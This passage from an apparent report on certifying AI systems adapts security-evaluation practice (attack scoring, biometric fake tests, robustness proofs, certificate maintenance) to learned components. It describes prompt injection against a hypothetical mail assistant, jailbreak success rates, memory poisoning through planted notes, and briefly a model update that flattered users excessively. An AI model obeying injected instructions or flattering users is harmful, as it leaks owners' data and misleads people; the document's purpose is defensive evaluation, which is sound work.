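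Even this verdict depends on how evaluators count effort. Suppose an expert with public information and an ordinary computer found the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final system. If the evaluator counts only the finder's 30 hours, the attack scores about 7 points and the product fails at the lowest step. Counting all 1,736 of the participants' hours as one person's work, or about ten months, raises the score to 25, and the product passes at the highest step. The finder's hours alone seem too low a count, since most participants found nothing. The total seems too high, because many participants repeated each other's work and a real attacker might be among the best. Smart-card evaluators rarely face this choice, because a small team of specialists does the whole search.

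**Certify a rate under a stated budget.** A certificate for the mail assistant might contain this invented statement:

Ten experienced testers, who knew how every defence worked, attempted 10,000 attacks over four weeks. Twelve of their emails made version 3.1 send an internal document to an outsider.

Buyers could use this rate to compare two assistants, and developers would have a reason to improve. However, the rate depends heavily on the testers. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results, so two laboratories could report very different rates for the same product. To make the rates easier to compare, each laboratory could first test its team on a reference model with known weaknesses and publish both results.

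The time budget also has to be large. France's standard short evaluation allows 25 person-days, or about 200 hours. If high-risk vulnerabilities turn up once every 1,736 hours on average, a laboratory would have only about an 11% chance of finding one in that time, and would probably report that the classifiers had withstood every attack.

A success rate is also a poor measure of what happens after the first success, when the attacker can stop experimenting and reuse the text that worked. The attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models that Dziemian and colleagues tested. A certificate should therefore state the overall rate, how long the testers needed for their first success, and how reliably that attack worked again.

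An evaluator can certify only the limit on damage, by assuming that an attacker controls everything the model writes and checking that the surrounding code still prevents the declared harms. This follows David C's advice to consider what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. The result is an ordinary pass or fail, and it remains valid against new kinds of injection that act only through the model's output.

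Permission checks in a tool layer cannot replace the constitutional classifiers. If a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the text itself is harmful, and no tool layer can check afterwards whether the reader is allowed to have it. For such products, a certificate could cover only resistance to attacks within a stated budget.

For the mail assistant, the limit on damage is the best basis for a verdict. The laboratory could still attack the model and publish the success rate in the certification report, with a note that the rate did not affect the verdict. A buyer would then know which harms the code prevents and how often the assistant is likely to be tricked into attempting them.

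## Face and fingerprint recognition as certified learned components

Laboratories already pass or fail learned components that sometimes make mistakes. A phone that unlocks by face stores a template, which is a set of numbers computed from images of its owner's face. When someone looks at the camera, the phone computes the same kind of numbers, scores their similarity to the template, and unlocks if the score exceeds a threshold. In modern products a trained neural network usually computes the numbers, so evaluators measure how often the component is wrong instead of inspecting a written rule.

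### Errors with ordinary users and errors with fakes

The developer declares two error rates for ordinary users. The false accept rate is the share of attempts by strangers, showing their own face or finger, that the product accepts. The false reject rate is the share of attempts by the rightful user that it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second, so the laboratory has to measure both at the same setting.

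The developer can also declare how often the product accepts a fake, such as a printed photograph or a gelatine finger. Biometric standards call the use of a fake a presentation attack. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) warns that the false accept rate does not show how a product behaves under a dedicated attack. A phone might accept a stranger only once in 100,000 attempts and still unlock for any photograph of its owner.

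ISO/IEC 19989, which adapts the Common Criteria to biometric products, also treats recognition performance and the detection of fakes separately, in Parts 2 and 3. Part 1 sets out the framework.

The Biometrics Security international Technical Community (BIO-iTC), which includes companies, government agencies, laboratories and academics, has turned these rates into security functional requirements. Its draft *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026), an add-on to a protection profile, allows at most 0.01% false accepts and 5% false rejects. A product may accept at most 15% of fakes at the lowest level of fake detection and 7% at the two higher levels. A requirement for the mail assistant's filter could take the same form.

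The FIDO Alliance certifies biometric login components at four levels:

| Requirement | Level 1 | Level 1+ | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the test of ordinary errors | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| False accepts, at most | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| False rejects, at most | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Accepted fakes of any one type, at most | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |

Another passage in the same document assigns the false accept limits to the levels differently, but the numbers of people tested fit the table. At levels 1 and 2, the developer must also submit its own test data to support a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000, a rate that a test with 25 people cannot establish.

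### How many people a claimed rate needs

Suppose a developer claims that its product accepts at most 1 stranger in 10,000. With no errors in n independent trials, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n, so the laboratory needs about 30,000 trials. It does not need 30,000 people, because it can store everyone's data and compare each person with all the others. With 245 people, this gives

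245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 pairs, and 3 / 29,890 ≈ 0.01%.

The FIDO Alliance accepts 80% confidence, where the limit is 1.61/n, or about 0.005% with the same pairs. At that confidence, 180 people would be enough, so the required 245 leave some margin.

The pairs are not fully independent, because one person with a very common type of face could cause several errors. If errors occur, the laboratory uses bootstrapping. It draws a new group of 245 from the people it tested, in which some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the error rate. It repeats this at least 1,000 times. The product passes if at least 80% of the recalculated rates are below the limit. In a simulation with 298,900 comparisons, a product could make 23 errors and still pass, an observed rate of 1 in 13,000.

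Testing whether a system mistakes one person for another takes little work per comparison, because each participant can be compared with all the others. This doesn't reduce the work of testing with fakes, which someone has to make and present to the sensor one at a time.

### Testing with fake fingers and faces

The test of fakes starts from a catalogue. According to BIO-iTC's *BIO PAD Toolbox Overview*, its catalogue draws on research papers and members' experience, and evaluators use only manufactured fakes, not natural body parts such as dead eyes. The FIDO Alliance groups fakes by the effort they take:

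| Level | Time and skill | Example for a face | Example for a fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day, no special skill | Photograph from social media, on paper or a screen | Print left on the device, photographed and printed |
| B | Up to a week, some skill | Paper mask, or a video of the person | Gelatine or silicone cast from a mould |
| C | More than a week, expert | Silicone mask | High-resolution 3D-printed finger |

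A laboratory then proceeds as follows:

1. It selects six types of fake from Level A and eight from Level B, and tailors four of the eight to the product's technology. It does not have to test Level C.
2. It makes one fake of each type for each of 15 people, 210 in all.
3. It checks that the fakes are good enough, for example by using them to unlock a system that has no fake detection.
4. It presents each fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts per type and 2,100 in total.
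5. It counts the accepted fakes separately for each type. A product may accept 22 of 150 under the 15% limit, or 10 under the 7% limit.

The third step deals with a common problem in security testing, where an attack fails only because the evaluator prepared it badly. A laboratory could do the same for the mail assistant by first trying each malicious email on a version without defences.

The limits on fakes are statistically weaker than those on ordinary errors, because the laboratory compares the observed share directly with the limit and adds no margin for chance. If a product accepts fakes in 10 of 150 attempts, the observed rate is 6.7%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 11%. Even that figure assumes that the ten attempts with each fake are independent, which they probably are not.

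The laboratory must also give the developer its recipes and materials well before the test, which means the developer could train its detector on fakes made from them. Once the developer has the recipes for the four tailored types, those types no longer make the test harder to predict.

### When one good fake is enough to fail

Guidance for Common Criteria evaluators is stricter about successful attacks. Common Criteria's *Characterizing Attacks to Fingerprint Verification Mechanisms* (2011) defines measures for the share of users' accounts that an attack opens and the average number of attempts needed to open each one. In its example, gummy fingers open nine of ten accounts, four after three attempts and five after two. The success rate is therefore 90%, and the average is (4 × 3 + 5 × 2) / 9 = 2.44 attempts.

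But the verdict does not depend on either number. The product fails if the evaluator finds a "golden fake", such as one made from a particular gelatine that opens three to five accounts almost at the first attempt, even if the product rejects fakes made of silicone, plasticine and glue. By contrast, under the FIDO Alliance's rules, a product would pass if it accepted one person's gelatine finger ten times out of ten and rejected the other 140 attempts.

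The evaluator still has to score the attack's difficulty. As with smart cards, the Common Criteria guidance is to add the effort of finding the attack to the effort of repeating it. A product gets no rating if any successful attack scores below 20, and it needs more than 42 points to count as resistant to High attack potential.

In an invented example, a proficient attacker with easy access to the product spends three weeks developing a gelatine recipe for a fake fingerprint, using specialised equipment, which scores 12 points. Someone equally skilled then uses the recipe within a day with ordinary equipment, which adds 4. The total of 16 is too low for any rating. Fingerprints count as public under the guidance, so obtaining the victim's print adds no points. The guidance's sample scores also assume an unpublished attack, which matters because most of the points come from finding it.

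The FIDO Alliance's limits therefore show how well a product handles a set of known fakes on average, while the Common Criteria score shows whether the stated attacker has the resources to attack with the best fake the evaluator found.

### What a certificate for a phone can leave out

A phone maker can combine BIO-iTC's module with the protection profile for mobile devices. The sec-certs index lists version 1.1 of the module, *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification*, as active since September 2022, at EAL1. The mobile device profile covers the password, the response to repeated failures and the isolated part of the phone that processes biometric data. The biometric module adds the recognition. A certificate based on both would give a buyer some assurance that strangers rarely unlock the phone with their own faces, and that other software on the phone cannot read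 the owner's biometric template.

A certificate for face recognition might give no assurance that the system rejects a photograph of the user's face. Under the 2026 draft, the developer can select "no PAD" (no presentation attack detection) and still conform. BSI (2021) likewise puts fake detection in a separate package of its biometric protection profile. Two phones could therefore conform to the same module even if evaluators tested only one of them with fakes, and a buyer would have to read the security targets to find out which.

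The module also covers only unlocking a device. BIO-iTC considers that payments and online banking need a separate profile with a higher assurance level, although many people use the same fingerprint sensor for these as for unlocking.

For the two higher levels of fake detection, the draft adds AVA_VAN.2 or AVA_VAN.3 for the biometric part of the phone. BIO-iTC drops the design evidence that these components normally require, because its evaluators attack the sensor with better fakes regardless of the design behind it. This is a useful precedent for AI because a protection profile for a learned filter could require tougher attacks without requiring a design description that nobody can write.

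The exemption has a drawback, however. BIO-iTC states that the added analysis does not focus on ways to bypass the sensor or feed it false data. A buyer who knows AVA_VAN.3 from other products might assume that evaluators had studied the implementation and looked for these attacks.

### AI-generated faces and altered data

The tests now include AI-generated faces, provided the attacker shows them to the camera. The FIDO Alliance added deepfake videos in 2023. Level A covers videos made from a single photograph with cheap, readily available tools, and Level B covers videos made from several images or a video. Level C covers videos from more sophisticated tools, and laboratories do not have to test it. As these tools become cheap and easy to use, a Level C video could move to a lower level, and the FIDO Alliance expects to update its ratings.

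In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a stored or generated video straight into the software. BIO-iTC's module makes this harder on a phone by requiring the connection between the sensor and the isolated processor to be separate from the main operating system. A bank that checks new customers remotely has less control, because the image comes from the customer's phone or laptop, and the customer may be an attacker.

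For these remote checks, the FIDO Alliance requires the developer to document its protection against injection, and the laboratory verifies only the documentation. Possible protections include projecting random colours onto the face or asking for a phrase the user could not have known in advance. They work only if the attacker cannot generate a suitable video in time, and faster AI tools could allow attackers to do so. The FIDO Alliance says future versions may add penetration tests.

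A separate standard on detecting injected biometric data, ISO/IEC 25456, was an approved project in March 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *LS to CCUF March 2025* (2025). Part 1 of ISO/IEC 19989 was also being revised and had reached its second working draft.

It is less clear whether certification covers adversarial examples. The FIDO Alliance's sample fakes for faces are all copies of the victim and do not include, for instance, patterned glasses that make a network mistake the wearer for someone else. Such glasses might also fail the quality check on fakes, because a pattern designed for one network may not fool the system the laboratory uses for the check.

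ISO/IEC 19989-2 covers digital alteration of the captured image only when the attack exploits the behaviour of the recognition algorithm. Adversarial examples do this, so an evaluator would have grounds to include them. The 2011 fingerprint guidance already covers hill climbing, a closely related attack in which the attacker changes the data step by step and keeps each change that raises the similarity score. Neither the FIDO Alliance nor BIO-iTC sets an acceptance limit for attacks of this kind.

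### Which conditions other AI systems share

Biometric evaluation depends on conditions that not every AI system meets.

| Condition | Checkout camera | Language model | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow task with a known right answer | Yes: each product has one correct label | No | Only for single outcomes, such as whether a document left the company |
| Attacks have to pass through a physical sensor | Yes, if nobody can upload images | No | No: anyone can send an email |
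| A limited set of fakes | Partly: someone can print endless sticker patterns | No | No |

The checkout comes closest to face and fingerprint recognition. A laboratory could measure how often the camera confuses ordinary products, then print a set number of stickers of each type and count how many fool the camera. The laboratory would still need evaluators who can design new stickers for this particular model, because a small change in a sticker's pattern can matter more than the material it is printed on.

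The physical sensor also limits how often an attacker can try. If a phone accepts a certain fake 7% of the time and asks for a PIN after five attempts, the attacker has about a 30% chance (1 − 0.93⁵) of getting in, assuming that the attempts are independent, which is already high for a product that passed. An email filter with the same 7% limit would offer little protection unless the developer also limited attempts. That would be harder to enforce, because an outsider can change email addresses much more easily than a thief can reset a phone's counter.

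## Mathematical proofs of robustness

Tests with fakes or malicious emails cover only the attacks that somebody tries, whereas a proof can cover every change to an input up to a stated size. Researchers call such a guarantee a robustness certificate. It applies to one model and usually to one input. Unlike a product certificate, it does not cover manuals, delivery or the software around the model.

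For the checkout camera, a robustness certificate might guarantee that the model still recognises a particular photograph of a wine bottle after an attacker changes any or all of its colour values by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers write this per-value limit as 2/255. Other certificates limit the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the ℓ₂ norm). An attacker can then change a few values a lot or many values slightly.

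### Calculating the range of possible outputs

Bound propagation starts with the range of values that each pixel could take and calculates, layer by layer, the range that each later number in the network could take. Suppose a tiny network looks at two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and computes

score = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 4.5 · max(0, x₁ − x₂).

A positive score means wine and a negative one means soft drink. Both pixels have a brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the score is 1. An attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1.

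Each pixel then lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Their sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second maximum between 0 and 0.2. The score therefore cannot fall below 0.8 − 4.5 × 0.2 = −0.1. This limit is negative, so the calculation does not rule out an error.

The limit is too pessimistic, however. The sum is 0.8 only when both pixels are at 0.4, and then their difference is zero. A complete verifier can resolve this by splitting the problem in two:

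1. If x₁ is at most x₂, the second maximum is zero and the score is at least 0.8.
2. If x₁ is greater than x₂, the score simplifies to 5.5x₂ − 3.5x₁, which is at least 5.5 × 0.4 − 3.5 × 0.6 = 0.1.

The score stays positive in both cases, so no permitted change makes the network classify the wine as a soft drink. Bound propagation without splitting is faster but may fail to certify a safe network. With enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample, but each split can double the number of cases, and the general problem is NP-complete.

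### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare these programs every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

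The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017 are now easy to verify. Some of the original proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

| Network in the 2026 competition | Parameters | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Five inputs, such as distance and speed |
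| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of 1/255 to small images |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to small images |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | Five inputs |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | From one changed pixel to all of them |

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the number of parameters. On the image generators, α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 questions, but these networks have only five inputs that can vary. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, which have far fewer parameters than the largest generator but 3,072 inputs, it settled 160 of 200. The transformers are the networks in the table most similar to language models, but their designers made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers had a chance of settling the questions, whereas large language models have billions of parameters.

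Researchers summarise a classifier's results as its certified accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a proof holds. The 2026 competition included questions about six classifiers that their developer, Konstantin Kaulen, describes as state of the art. The table gives the higher certified accuracy of the two networks in each setting. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger ones in 200 classes.

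| Image set | Permitted change per colour value | Accuracy without changes | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

Training for provable robustness greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, which is well over 95% on CIFAR-10 for classifiers without such guarantees. Computing time also limits the results. A wider network for the first setting was more accurate on unaltered images (85.4%) but had a lower certified accuracy (60.3%), and the verifier reached its 1,000-second time limit on 14.3% of the images. The network may be robust on some of those images even though this could not be proved.

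### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image, run the classifier on each copy and return the most frequent answer. They proved that no change with a total size below R can alter this answer, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

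Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most frequent answer, and p_B is the probability that it gets the second most frequent. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a normally distributed value has a 99% chance of being less than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.

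Suppose σ is 0.5, and the classifier answers "wine" for 99% of the noisy copies and "soft drink" for 1%. Then

R = (0.5/2) × (2.326 − (−2.326)) ≈ 1.16.

The proof works because noisy copies of the original image overlap with those of the altered image. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance d, the probability of "wine" can fall from 0.99 to no lower than Φ(2.326 − d/0.5). This bound is about one half at d = 1.16, so "wine" keeps its majority at every smaller distance. The formula assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to classifiers of any size.

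A total change of 1.16 is still small. With it, an attacker could change 1,000 colour values by about nine steps each, or change all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, at the size classifiers usually process, by less than one step each.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies and used a cautious lower limit. This leaves a chance of up to 0.1% that a stated radius is wrong. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a checkout that ran the classifier once per photograph would not have it. Voting with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the vote was too close to give an answer for 12% of the images.

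In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet for total changes up to 0.5, 37% up to 1, 19% up to 2 and 12% up to 3. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised the accuracy for changes up to 0.5 to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. These percentages are not comparable with those from VNN-COMP, because VNN-COMP limits the change to each colour value separately and its results do not depend on random sampling.

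### Guarantees for language models

A guarantee for text needs a different measure of change from the one used for images, because words cannot shift by two steps out of 255 as pixel values can. The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP is one attempt at this. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters uses them to sort the sentences into two classes. One version recognises when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions. The benchmark's designers generated variants of each sentence with the same meaning and found the smallest box that contains the variants' numbers. The verifier has to prove that the network puts every point in the box in the right class.

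The two best tools settled all 1,080 questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But the proofs do not cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers, and a rewording that the designers did not generate may fall outside the box. A developer could use such a network to filter the mail assistant's incoming messages, but could not claim that it recognises every version of a malicious instruction.

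SmoothLLM, by Alexander Robey and colleagues, adapts the majority vote to jailbreaks. It randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's reactions. According to the formula in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), if each of N copies independently defeats the jailbreak with probability α, the vote defeats it with probability

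∑ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, the result is 99.4% if α is 0.8, but only 37% if α is 0.4.

The guarantee's calculation of α assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because the success rate falls gradually as more characters change, and proposed a guarantee that allows for some attacks surviving. The new guarantee depends on measurements of known attacks, but an attacker can look for an instruction that survives more changes, such as one in plain English, which usually remains understandable with a few typing errors.

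Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide tokens instead of changing characters. Each copy keeps the system prompt and a random selection of k of the user's N tokens. A specially trained version of the Llama-3 model decides from these fragments whether to refuse, and the majority wins. If an attacker replaces R tokens, the chance that a copy contains none of them is

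q = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k).

Only copies that contain a replaced token can change their vote. If q is the share of copies without one, the majority is safe when its lead, p_A − p_B, exceeds 2(1 − q). For a request of 20 tokens and copies that each keep five of them, q is 55% when two tokens are replaced, so about 95% of the copies must agree. When three are replaced, q is 40% and the required lead exceeds 100%, which is impossible.

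Cheng and colleagues print a weaker condition, p_A − p_B > 1 − 2q, which does not support the guarantee. Suppose a request has three tokens and each of three copies keeps a different one. Two copies lead to a refusal and the third does not. For one replaced token, q is 2/3, so the printed condition holds. But an attacker can reverse the majority by replacing one of the two tokens that led to refusals. A laboratory that accepts a proof as evidence would have to check its derivation as carefully as the program that applies it.

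In tests, the method still cut the success rate of one kind of automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model remained useful on 94.1% of harmless requests. The developer has to retrain the model, and then run it many times for each request.

Counting changed tokens is a suitable way to measure attacks that add a few strange words to a request the model would otherwise refuse, but not prompt injection. The competitor who wants the price list writes the whole email, so there is no original text to compare it with.

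### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO/IEC's committee for AI has begun to standardise mathematical evidence of robustness, separately from the working group responsible for the Common Criteria. Part 2 of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) covers formal methods. The developer describes the system mathematically, then defines the requirement. A tool returns a proof that the system meets the requirement, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

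To claim that a model's output is stable, the developer has to state the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the property that should hold, and the inputs must have measurable attributes with limits. A local property covers inputs close to one example, such as all versions of a photograph of a car rotated by up to five degrees, while a global property covers every possible input. ISO/IEC notes that global properties are harder to specify when individual inputs have no meaning of their own. Developers can therefore write global properties for the distance between two aircraft, but hardly for single pixels.

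Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), on statistical methods, was still a draft in December 2025. It requires the developer to specify the disturbances the system should withstand, set thresholds before the assessment and justify both. The developer must also test meaningful combinations of disturbances, such as poor light together with a dirty lens. For deliberate attacks, the draft suggests measuring how often the model is wrong when standard attack programs may change the input by up to a fixed amount.

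The draft acknowledges that statistical methods are "not sound", meaning that they can miss violations that a proof would have ruled out. The suggested attack test has the weakness that Nasr and colleagues exposed in defences for language models, because a standard attack program may fail where an attack designed for that model succeeds. Both parts could still help anyone writing a protection profile, who would otherwise have to invent a definition of "robust". The profile would have to set the threshold, because the draft leaves it to the developer.

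### Proofs as evidence for high assurance levels

A robustness proof has the precision that EAL6 and EAL7 demand of formal evidence. The checkout's developer could declare this function:

> For at least 60% of the photographs in [test set], the model names the right product, and no change of up to 2/255 per colour value alters its answer.

An evaluator could confirm the claim with a verifier, without reading the weights or working out what any layer does. But the formal evidence at these levels has to show that a security policy always holds and that the design implements it. The proofs for the checkout would hold only near the photographs in the test set, so the next customer's photograph may have no guarantee unless the checkout verifies each new photograph as it arrives. Global proofs about small networks with meaningful inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks, come much closer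 to what the two levels require.

The evaluator would also have to trust the verifier. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, but another tool gave 94 and a third gave 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late programming error. Many verifiers also treat the model's arithmetic as exact, but real computers round numbers, so a model close to the limit may behave differently in use than in the proof. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to write out their proofs, which a second, simpler program could check. A certification body would have good reason to require such proofs.

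The larger problem is that attackers seldom limit themselves to tiny changes. The thief's sticker completely changes a small part of the picture, so a guarantee for 2/255 does not cover it. Evaluators who score attacks by effort would find the sticker first, because it needs no access to the camera's data. A proof about tiny changes is more useful where an attacker can alter the data but has to stay unnoticed, or where the concern is ordinary sensor noise.

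Some proofs cover changes that an attacker is more likely to make. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal developed *PatchCleanser* (2022), which covers parts of the picture in turn and compares the classifier's answers. It guarantees the right answer for 62.1% of ImageNet photographs against any square patch that covers up to 2% of the picture, wherever the attacker puts it. For the checkout, this guarantee is more relevant than a limit on each colour value, although the thief could use a larger sticker. A protection profile that accepts proofs should therefore base the permitted change on the threats it lists, not on what verifiers handle well.

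### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose proofs about an AI system's effects on the world instead of its response to altered inputs. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that others can check.

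The proof about the mail assistant's tool layer is a small example of the idea. Its world model consists of messages, recipients and lists of permitted readers, and its specification is the reader rule. Dalrymple and colleagues have much more ambitious uses in mind, including for systems that could otherwise cause catastrophes.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model of the world and not to the world itself. He argues that the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, depend on biology that nobody can model or measure precisely enough for a proof. He doubts that advances in AI will remove this obstacle soon.

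Dalrymple and colleagues accept that every guarantee depends on the world model, and they allow models that express uncertainty. They also expect AI to help write the models and the proofs. The 2026 competition offers some evidence that AI can help with the proofs. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions, only 56 fewer than the winner, and its two developers had built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. But the competition supplied the specifications. For a system that designs drugs or runs a power grid, someone would still have to write down which outcomes count as harm and show that the world model includes the ways they could happen.

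## Keeping a certificate valid as models and attacks change

A proof about a neural network holds for one set of weights, and a product certificate holds for one version in one configuration. When the developer of a certified firewall publishes a security patch, customers can either install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with its known flaw. Patel points out that certification bodies take longer to approve a patched version than attackers take to exploit the flaw.

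### Minor and major changes

The Common Criteria procedures for such cases, called assurance continuity, let laboratories reuse earlier results. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the board that maintains the standard, describes the steps. The developer writes an impact analysis report that lists every change and the evidence it affects, from the security target to the vulnerability analysis. The certification body then decides whether the changes are minor or major.

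After a minor change, the certification body adds the new version to the existing certificate's listing and publishes a short maintenance report. The developer does the testing, and a laboratory is involved only if the development environment has changed. After a major change, a laboratory re-evaluates the product and the certification body issues a new certificate. The 2021 rules generally allowed maintenance for two years after certification. Schemes have since moved to version 3.1 of the rules, dated February 2024. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025) names that version as the basis of the Swedish procedures.

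The EU's Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, has similar procedures. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), a change is major if it "may adversely impact the assurance expressed in the EUCC certificate", and minor if it does not. Correcting an exploitable vulnerability is an example of a major change, and several minor changes can together amount to one. The main periods come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024):

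| Subject | Period |
|---|---|
| Validity of a certificate | At most five years, or longer if the national authority approves |
| Review before expiry | The holder may request it in the last nine months |
| Breach of the scheme's rules | The holder has at most 30 days to propose a remedy |
| Suspension | At most 42 days, which the national authority can extend to a year in total |
| Patch under a certified procedure | The holder reports or submits it within five working days |
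| Checks by national authorities | At least 4% of certificates each year, chosen by risk |

If the 4% were a random sample, a certificate would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.96⁵) of being checked during its five years.

The patch procedure eases the customer's dilemma. A developer can have its method of making and installing patches evaluated with the product, and may then install certain patches before anyone reviews them. If a patch affects only functions outside the target of evaluation, the developer reports it and the certificate stays the same. The developer must send the laboratory any patch that makes a minor change agreed in advance, or that corrects a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects. Other major changes go through the ordinary review.

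### New attacks on an unchanged product

Maintenance gives no assurance against attacks discovered after certification. To get that assurance, the holder needs a re-assessment, in which the original laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis on the unchanged product. The laboratory rescores known attacks, since they may have become easier, and searches for new ones.

If re-assessment showed that a product no longer reached its certified level, the CCDB rules of 2021 let the holder keep the certificate only if it published the result, with the lower level shown publicly. EUCC is stricter, because the certification body must withdraw the certificate, although it may issue another with a different scope. But EUCC sets no interval for re-assessments, so a holder can wait until the certificate is about to expire.

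Holders must also watch for vulnerabilities between reviews, including in third-party components. When one is discovered, the holder analyses its impact and, where applicable, calculates the attack potential. If the attack needs more effort than the certificate covers, the certificate remains valid. Otherwise the holder must propose a remedy, and if none exists, the certification body withdraws the certificate.

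Developers of language models would find this last rule hard to meet. Suppose the mail assistant's model is certified to resist instructions hidden in emails, and somebody finds an attack that takes little effort. If David C of the NCSC is right that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated, the developer could block the email used in the attack but might have no remedy for the underlying weakness. A certification body would have to decide whether the vulnerability is that specific attack or the weakness behind it.

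### Evaluation times and release intervals

Developers can release several models in the months or years that a Common Criteria evaluation takes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 a little over ten weeks later on 5 February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.7 in April. At one release every ten weeks, a nine-month evaluation would last almost four release cycles. Even France's short evaluation, which has a standard limit of eight weeks, would end only about two weeks before the next release if it started on the day a model came out, and ANSSI would still have to review the report.

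A certificate remains valid when a newer model comes out. Suppliers usually keep older models available for a time, and a company that runs an open model on its own computers can keep using it indefinitely. But a company that rents its model has to switch when the supplier retires it, probably long before a five-year certificate expires.

### Changes without a new version name

Much of what determines an AI system's behaviour can change while the model keeps its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that the model had begun to flatter users excessively, and started to withdraw the update within days. Customers saw the same model name throughout. The mail assistant could change in at least five ways without a new model name:

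| What changes | Who changes it | Possible effect on the price-list attack |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer, or an administrator at the customer | A new line such as "always answer suppliers fully" makes the attacker's request look legitimate |
| Filters | The developer, perhaps daily | A correction that lets more ordinary mail through also lets the malicious email through |
| Connected tools | The tool's supplier | A new calendar function can send invitations with attachments |
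| Memory | The assistant itself, during use | An email plants a false note that the attacker is a trusted partner |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on the customer's own examples | The customer | The model learns to answer every request in the company's style and refuses less often |

Under EUCC, a product sold with reference to a certificate must be "strictly identical" to the certified one, so a copy of the assistant with different weights would not qualify. Since December 2025, certification bodies have been allowed to certify a product series, which is a set of products with the same functional basis and security needs. A developer might try to declare all its customers' fine-tuned versions as one series, but the laboratory would have to know in advance how much fine-tuning could change them.

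Memory is harder to fit into the procedure because it changes without a release. The laboratory would probably test the assistant with an empty memory, while a customer's assistant may have a year of notes that influence its decisions. An evaluator should therefore also test it with a full memory that includes notes planted by an attacker.

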